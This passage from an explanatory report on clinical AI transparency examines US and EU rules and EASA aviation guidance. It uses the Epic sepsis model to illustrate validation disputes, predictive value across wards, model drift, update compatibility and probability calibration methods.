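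Most of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters argued the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label and argued that they can reveal whether a tool is prone to biased or incorrect results, for example by showing which patients the training data reflect. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a warning that removing the cards would end the only federal transparency mandate for clinical AI inside certified health records, which support more than 96% of US hospitals. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes, but its short statement does not mention the cards.

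The commenters make the stronger argument about readers. A nurse's failure to open a model card during a night shift is weak evidence about the card's value to a committee deciding whether to buy the model. The lack of demonstrated benefit is also weak evidence, because the requirement had applied for just under a year when the proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) (HTI-5), appeared on 29 December 2025. That left little time to study the requirement's effects. ONC's estimate that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

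ONC's reference to the FDA is more convincing for tools that are devices. Many tools in health records are not, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the anti-discrimination rule remains for those. That rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to the hospital and not to the supplier. The hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out whether its decision-support tools use variables such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The source attributes included whether a tool used many of these variables. From 28 December, the certification rule will no longer require suppliers to provide this information, but hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find it.

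A hospital can get much of this back by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. For the sepsis alert, the contract might also require the supplier to disclose when it has no outside validation, to give notice before changing the alert's threshold, and to let the hospital export every alert for its own analysis. The hospital needs that export because monitoring is now largely its responsibility. Device makers must still report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but a steady fall in sensitivity may never lead to such a report.

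Nonalgorithmic also recommends logging which outputs staff override and how long each review takes. To show why, it cites a pilot in Texas in which an AI system approved 62% of requests for Medicare to cover a treatment. Clinicians' reviews raised the share to 84%, reversing more than half of the system's refusals. Overrides of a bedside alert, such as one for sepsis, would be harder to interpret than these payment decisions, because staff can be wrong to override the alert. The hospital would have to compare each decision with the patient's later diagnosis.

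### The EU AI Act

Most of the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity and water, and systems that triage emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. For the sepsis alert, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

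Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could do harm. They must also describe the human oversight the system needs and how to maintain it. The provider must give performance figures for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply with a model whose output comes with no explanation, provided that the hospital using it can still interpret the output and use it appropriately.

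Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a doctor may know about automation bias and still accept a bad recommendation. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

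Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. For Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people, the hospital must tell those people it is using one. A provider or deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, although each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

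Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. A householder who loses power after a grid operator follows a model's advice therefore has no such right, and neither does a patient if the model is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

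None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the duties for high-risk medical devices begin a year later than planned. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital that buys an alert in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without the protection of Article 13, unless its contract provides equivalent protection.

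The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The articles contain no numbers, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specifications providers can test. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its *Official Journal*, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline in 2025. The European Commission proposed the delay that November and gave the lack of standards as a main reason. By then, the two bodies had adopted emergency measures to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026. Even when finished, the standards will probably cover the contents of an instruction manual more fully than the decisions people make after reading it.

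These articles may stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of EU device law that would move devices to the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own legislation. A supplier's transparency duties would then come mainly from device law.

### Aviation

For software that advises pilots or air traffic controllers, the AI Act works through aviation safety rules rather than imposing its high-risk duties directly. Article 108 obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes those rules for AI. The requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26 or the right to an explanation in Article 86.

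EASA's 2024 concept paper separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operations from those that developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need before or afterwards. For the second group, EASA expects the company applying for approval to identify each audience and its needs, choose methods that meet them, and record enough data to reconstruct what the system and its user did.

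The objectives for operations are more specific than anything in Article 13. For each output that matters to a task, the applicant works out what explanation the user needs. The explanation must be clear, valid, and useful for judging whether the advice is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and its timing should suit the urgency of the decision. Users should be able to ask for more, and should see how reliable the output is. The system must also monitor whether it is still operating within its design conditions.

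These objectives would be easy to turn into a specification for the tool that helps controllers space landing aircraft. If an aircraft is of a rare type and the model's prediction of its speed is unusually uncertain, the controller needs to know early enough to leave a larger gap. An explanation that arrives after the aircraft has slowed down is useful only to an investigator. The controller doesn't need to know how the model made the prediction.

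The concept paper is guidance, so applicants can legally depart from it. In November 2025 EASA began to turn it into regulation with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal was open for comment until February 2026. It covers systems that assist people and those that work with people under human supervision. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. In the meantime, EASA can still refuse to certify a product under its existing rules if the applicant cannot show that it is safe.

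### Which rules cover the sepsis alert

| Rule | Does it cover the alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Yes | It warns of a life-threatening condition and supports an urgent decision |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Until 28 December 2026 | Only if it comes as part of a certified health record |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Yes | It applies to the hospital, if the hospital receives federal funds |
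| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | From 2 August 2028 | EU device law requires an outside body to assess it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not on an ordinary ward | It is not an Annex III use, unless staff use it to triage emergency patients |
| EASA's objectives | No | They apply only to aviation |

In the United States, the FDA gives almost exactly this case as an example of a device. Its example is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. This software fails the third criterion because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output or directive, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical. It would still be a device even if the supplier published all 31 source attributes and explained every alert.

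In the EU, the alert is a medical device because its purpose is to help diagnose disease. Device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class when a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm, and software in those classes needs an outside assessment. Because the alert needs this assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. If the hospital moved it to the emergency department and used it to decide whom to treat first, it could also fall under Annex III of the Act. Patients would then have a right to know about it, and in some cases to have its role explained.

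These rules would give the hospital only part of the protection set out in its own five requirements. Article 13 will require the supplier to state the alert's limits and, where appropriate, to give figures for groups of patients, but it sets no maximum gap between the stated figures and the results on the ward. EASA expects an indication of how reliable each output is, but no rule in the table requires this for a sepsis alert. None of the rules sets a pass mark for predictability or reliance, so the hospital has to put its own pass marks in the contract and run the tests itself.

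## Stating what the model can do and where it fails

The first of the hospital's five requirements is a one-page statement of the sepsis alert's limits. Staff can act on a limit only if they can tell when it applies and know what to do about it. For example, a nurse can act on "The alert misses many patients who take steroids, so check them yourself," but not on "The model may be less accurate in some patients," which is true of every model.

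### What goes on the page

A full statement for the alert might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Prompts nurses and doctors on adult wards to examine a patient for sepsis |
| Excluded uses | Maternity, children and emergency triage, where nobody has tested it; ruling out sepsis in any patient |
| Required inputs | Temperature, pulse and blood pressure from the last 4 hours and a blood count from the last 24. If one is missing, the screen shows "no score", which does not mean low risk |
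| Patients tested | 1,000 adults in this hospital, 100 of them with sepsis |
| Performance | Flags 60 of every 100 septic patients (plausible range 50 to 70). Of every 100 alerts, 33 are correct (27 to 40) |
| Known failures | Of the 40 septic patients it missed, 30 were taking steroids, which can suppress fever. Check these patients yourself |
| When to switch it off | Alerts for more than 25% of patients in a week; laboratory results not arriving; an update that the hospital has not tested. The senior nurse on duty decides |

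Excluded uses need their own entry because a model can look suitable for a task its developers did not design it for. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. When researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, it gave inadequate recommendations.

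The ranges show how much evidence supports a figure. If a supplier tested the alert on only ten septic patients and it caught six, the supplier could also advertise a sensitivity of 60%, but the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%.

### The same alert on another ward

Suppose the hospital moves the alert to a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis instead of 10%, and its sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same. If $p$ is the share of patients with sepsis, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the positive predictive value is

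$$PPV = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 60 | 12 |
| False alerts | 120 | 131 |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 8% |

On the first ward one alert in three is correct, and on the second about one in twelve. The model is the same, but the second ward has far fewer patients with sepsis and slightly more without it, who can trigger false alarms. A supplier could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both wards and still badly mislead the second about how many alerts will be correct. The statement should therefore give each ward's positive predictive value and the share of its patients who had sepsis.

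Sensitivity and specificity usually differ between groups of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a US supplier of health records, on 31,951 hospital stays. Overall, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Only 0.7% of patients under 34 had sepsis, so the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 3% for them. The actual value was 23%, because the model's specificity in younger patients was 99%, although its sensitivity was only 35%. A hospital can use the formula for a first estimate, but should replace that estimate with results from a test on the new ward.

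### The Epic Sepsis Model

A dispute over the first of the two versions of Epic's sepsis model shows how a supplier's figures can be accurate and still mislead. Epic released that version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic had developed it from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

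In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

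In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

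Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital needs to do (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caught fewer than 33% of the cases. The threshold also cannot explain the lower AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

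Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had complained that such patients made up only 7% of those with sepsis. Both were probably describing the same result, since 183 is 7% of 2,552. Whether finding 183 extra patients justifies alerts on 18% of everyone admitted depends on how a hospital weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

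Other evidence favoured the model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the model was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. A model that ranks patients poorly could still reduce deaths if its alerts speed up treatment for a few, but an association can't establish that the alerts prevented any deaths.

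Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. But hospitals needed the accuracy figure of "0.76 to 0.83" to be accompanied by an explanation of what Epic had counted as sepsis and when.

A second Michigan study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the timing matters. The researchers took the scores the model had given to 77,000 adults and calculated how often it ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one. It did so 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, little better than chance, using scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions from the tests and treatments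 they ordered.

The hospital's statement therefore also needs to include the definition of sepsis behind its figures and the latest time at which an alert counted as a success. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered a blood culture may be correct, but the doctor already suspects sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines signs of infection with organ failure. Hospitals can also tune the new model on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

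Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new model did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

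| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could get very poor results, because a score of 37 at Emory catches the same share of cases as a score of 14 at Michigan. MetroHealth had the least sepsis but not the lowest positive predictive value, because the model raised so few false alarms there. The researchers found that the model worked less well at specialist referral hospitals, where patients have more complex illnesses and sepsis tends to develop later in the stay. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the first version also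 did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, so the input requirement affects a large share of the people the model is supposed to help. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

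Even with an agreed definition of sepsis, the model's measured performance can change greatly depending on whether its scores are judged per patient or per hour. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. The usual analysis counts each patient once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one using this method. When they judged the scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

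The second analysis is closer to a nurse's experience because nurses receive alerts one at a time. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. They tested the untuned model, whereas Wong and colleagues judged the tuned version score by score over 12 hours and obtained an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85. A buyer should ask for figures per alert as well as per patient, with the hospital's own muting rule switched on.

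### Model cards, Model Facts and TRIPOD+AI

Developers can use existing formats to report this information. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document published with a model. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Model cards are mainly for other developers. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians as the Model Facts label, based on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. The label covers when to use the model's output in a decision and when not to.

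TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard for journal articles that develop or test a medical prediction model. The four-system study of Epic's model followed it, which is one reason outsiders can see how many patients the researchers excluded and why. The standard helps reviewers and hospital analysts, but it isn't meant to guide nurses.

Newer templates include more of the information a hospital ward needs. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) requires confidence intervals, known types of error, uses to avoid, and which decisions the model should inform and which should not be automated. *SMART* includes a plan for monitoring the model after installation.

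A template is useful only if developers complete it. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Because these models are popular, the average card may well be worse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that cards describe training data and intended use fairly well but are weak on limitations and evaluation. Independent tests have also found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and what users get.

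### What medical device makers disclose

The public record on medical devices is even less complete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's published summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and only 6% reported positive predictive value. Almost half omitted the study design, more than half omitted the sample size, and 96% omitted patient demographics. Only 6% mentioned any risk to health. From 2021 onwards, more summaries reported how well the device worked (36%, up from 24%), but fewer reported a safety assessment (13%, down from 37%).

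The gaps persisted in 2024, when the FDA authorised 168 such devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found complete figures for sensitivity and specificity in fewer than a fifth of the summaries. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* gave the public documentation of 14 medical AI products between 6% and 61% of the available points. All 14 makers specified their product's inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where the training data came from.

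These audits cover public documents, so a missing figure doesn't mean nobody measured it. A hospital may be able to get it from the supplier before signing a contract, but a doctor who wants to check a device already in use usually has only the public record.

### Do clinicians read the statements?

There is little direct evidence about how often clinicians read such documents. ONC gave low readership as a reason for repealing its 31 source attributes, but limited access may have contributed as much as lack of interest. ONC's own earlier guidance, *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), told clinicians that nobody required them to review the attributes and that each hospital decided who could see them, where and when. It urged clinicians to ask for access. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European network, reports that model cards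 are not yet widely used in clinics and that clinicians lack the time, training and manufacturers' information to check products themselves.

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts about a model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD+AI checklist. No single format satisfied them. The clinicians wanted above all to know which patients the model had learned from, so they could compare those patients with the one they were treating. They found the AUC hard to interpret. Participants described the sections on limitations as underused, poorly highlighted and too vague. They wanted active warnings and brief information in their normal software, with more detail on request. All the clinicians worked in specialist or academic centres, and the interviews did not test what they would read on a busy day.

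The full page therefore probably belongs with the committee that buys and oversees the alert, and its most urgent lines belong on the ward's screen. If a patient takes steroids, for example, the record could show a note that the alert often misses cases in such patients. The nurse would see this note even when no alert has gone off.

### An experiment on disclosing strengths and weaknesses

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about an AI system's performance improves people's decisions. It asked 272 people, recruited online, to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Most participants also saw an AI system's prediction for each case, and 32 of the 40 predictions were right.

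| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the 80% figure, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

For the last group, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. It sorted people into categories, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right about others in the same category. This is close to a statement of known failures for each case.

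Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The researchers conclude that any information about performance helps, but this overstates the evidence for the general 80% figure, whose gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance. Participants who were told this figure followed the AI more often, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

The more specific figures helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants shown either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people had about twice the odds of following correct advice as those shown only the prediction. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four had a suitably low figure and four had a misleadingly high one. A low figure reduced the odds of following the incorrect advice by about 40% with confidence and 45% with accuracy for similar people. A misleadingly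 high figure almost tripled the odds with confidence and almost doubled them with accuracy for similar people. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

This suggests that describing which patients the sepsis alert misses will do more good than stating that it "misses 40% of cases", and that false reassurance can be worse than no reassurance. The participants, however, were members of the public who learned after every decision whether they had been right, and ward staff seldom get such prompt feedback.

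### How a true statement goes out of date

A hospital's patients can change faster than anyone updates the model's documentation. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. Within three weeks of the first case, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, but staff had planned their response around bacterial sepsis and fewer alerts.

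Epic's first model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a new prescribing policy could change patients' scores without any change in the patients. Alerts can also change medical practice, because staff who respond to them order more cultures and antibiotics. Studies that use Sepsis-3 count a case only if the patient had both, so an alert may help create the diagnoses that are later counted as its correct predictions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced.

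A model's performance can also decline over the years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly.

Counting alerts is the quickest way to notice a change, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. In the invented example, the alert flagged 180 of 1,000 patients. If nothing had changed, about 95% of batches of that size would produce between 156 and 204 alerts, so a batch with 240 alerts warrants investigation. The hospital can also track missing blood counts and the mix of patients.

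These counts don't show whether the alerts are right, and a fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a drop from 60% to 50%, the hospital needs results for about 190 septic patients. It would need about 1,900 patients on the original ward to find that many, or 9,500 on the ward where 2% have sepsis. Someone must also review the records of patients without an alert, because cases that nobody diagnosed will otherwise be missing from the figures. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 65% of non-federal US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, often without even testing them on their own patients first.

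### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can immediately make the statement wrong and the habits staff built on it unsuitable. Suppose nurses have learned that a sepsis alert misses patients on steroids. They check those patients carefully and find 80% of the cases the alert misses in that group, but only 20% of the cases it misses among other patients. Staff act on 90% of correct alerts. The supplier then releases a version that catches 70 of 100 septic patients instead of 60. It handles patients on steroids well but makes new mistakes with other patients, and the nurses still focus their checks on patients on steroids.

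| Of 100 septic patients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and staff act | 54 of 60 | 63 of 70 |
| Missed, on steroids, found by staff | 24 of 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Missed, not on steroids, found by staff | 2 of 10 | 5 of 25 |
| Unrecognised | 20 | 28 |

The model's sensitivity has risen by ten points, but eight more patients go unrecognised, so the hospital now exceeds its limit of 20. Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019. They measure an update's compatibility by how often it is still right in the cases the old version got right. Here the new version catches at most 45 of the 60 septic patients the old one caught, or 75%. They tested three kinds of high-stakes prediction and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new errors during training, which can reduce accuracy.

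Updates can also change what a given score means. The Michigan hospitals set the alert threshold for Epic's first model at 6, while the second version needed a threshold of 14 there to catch 60% of cases. A nurse who had learned to worry about a score of 10 would have to learn to read it differently.

The new sepsis alert could still be the better choice. To stay within the limit of 20, staff would have to find 17 of the 30 cases it misses, compared with 26 of the 40 missed by the old one, but they would first have to learn which kinds of patient the new alert misses. The hospital could run the new version silently alongside the old one, as the Tufts hospitals did with Epic's second model before showing its scores to staff, and list the kinds of patient on which the two disagree. It should also ask the supplier what changes are coming. The FDA lets makers submit a plan for future updates,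 but only 16.7% of the devices it authorised in 2024 were reported to have one.

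## Showing how sure the model is in each case

The hospital's second requirement is that each alert show the patient's probability of sepsis. The statement of limits gives how often the alert is right across many patients, but a nurse has to decide about one patient. The probability can help with that decision, as long as it matches how often patients given that number have sepsis.

### What "50%" has to mean

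A stated probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequency. Of all the patients to whom the model gives a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to have sepsis. If $\hat{P}$ is the stated risk and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with sepsis and 0 for anyone else, perfect calibration means that

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a model that picks one of several labels. If the model assigns 100 labels, each with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

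Errors in the displayed risk can change treatment. Suppose a doctor considers a missed case 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the patient's risk is $p$, treating is the better choice when $1.5p$ exceeds $1-p$, which is when the risk is above 40%. If the screen shows 50% and the true risk is 33%, the doctor will treat patients whose risk is below the doctor's own threshold.

To be useful, a model's stated risks must be calibrated and must also differ between patients who have sepsis and patients who don't. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose whom to examine.

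### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an analyst sorts past patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the average predicted risk in each band with the share who had sepsis. A reliability diagram plots the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the predicted risks are too high.

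The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ patients in $M$ bands, where band $B_m$ has an average stated risk $s_m$ and an observed rate $o_m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,|o_m - s_m|.$$

Suppose the sepsis alert's stated risks average 50% among the patients it flags and 5% among the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 180 | 820 |
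| Average stated risk | 50% | 5% |
| Patients with sepsis | 60 (33.3%) | 40 (4.9%) |
| Gap | 16.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Contribution to the ECE | 0.18 × 0.167 = 0.030 | 0.82 × 0.001 = 0.001 |

The model is 17 percentage points overconfident about the patients on whom staff act, but its ECE is only about 0.03 because the 820 patients who trigger no alert dominate the average. A supplier could present this ECE as an average error of three percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 0.167 here. The hospital similarly limits the gap to 10 points in every band of alerts, and this alert exceeds that limit.

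The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Suppose the model gave half of the 820 unflagged patients a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, and 20 patients in each half had sepsis. A single band containing all 820 has almost no gap. Splitting it into the two halves produces gaps of about 3 points in opposite directions and raises the ECE from 0.031 to 0.055, with no change in the model.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score for this reason. It is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$ over all patients, where $p_i$ is the stated risk and $y_i$ the outcome, so it needs no bands. A lower score is better. It also penalises a model that fails to separate patients. Giving everyone a 10% risk scores 0.090. The alert scores 0.083 if it gives every flagged patient 50% and everyone else 5%, and it would score 0.078 if it showed the observed rates instead.

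Bands with few alerts can show large gaps by chance. If the true rate is 33%, the observed rate will usually fall within about 6.5 points of it with 200 alerts, but only within about 13 points with 50. The requirement therefore sets a minimum of 200 alerts per band. At 180 alerts per 1,000 patients, the hospital needs about 1,100 patients to fill one band and 3,300 to fill three.

### Correcting the numbers

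Developers can often fix poor calibration without retraining the model. Before a neural network outputs a probability $p$, it computes a score called the logit, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and rises with the probability. Recalibration adjusts the logit and converts it back to a probability using $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, so the corrected probability is $\sigma(z/T)$. The developer chooses the $T$ that best fits cases held back from training. If a model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 90%, then $T = 2$ lowers that 90% to 75%, and it also lowers 99% to 91%. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. They attribute the original overconfidence to training, because once a large network classifies nearly all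 its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident.

Temperature scaling can't correct the sepsis alert, because the alert's risks are too high. Temperature scaling divides each risk's logit by a constant $T$, which corrects risks that are too extreme in both directions. A stated risk of 50% has a logit of 0, so it stays at 50% whatever the value of $T$.

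Platt scaling can shift the numbers as well as shrink them, because it fits two values, $a$ and $b$, and shows $\sigma(az+b)$. With $a = 0.77$ and $b = -0.69$, a stated 50% becomes 33% and a stated 5% becomes 4.9%, so the alert now shows the observed rates. Patients stay in the same order of risk, so if the hospital moves the alert threshold to match, the same 180 patients trigger alerts and the model still misses 40 cases.

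The correction holds only for patients like those used to fit it. On the ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, only 8% of alerts are correct, yet the corrected alert would still show 33%. If the two wards differ only in how common sepsis is, lowering $b$ by a further 1.69 gives the right figure. If the patients differ in other ways, the hospital has to refit the correction on local cases. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration and accuracy both get worse as patients or images depart from the training data.

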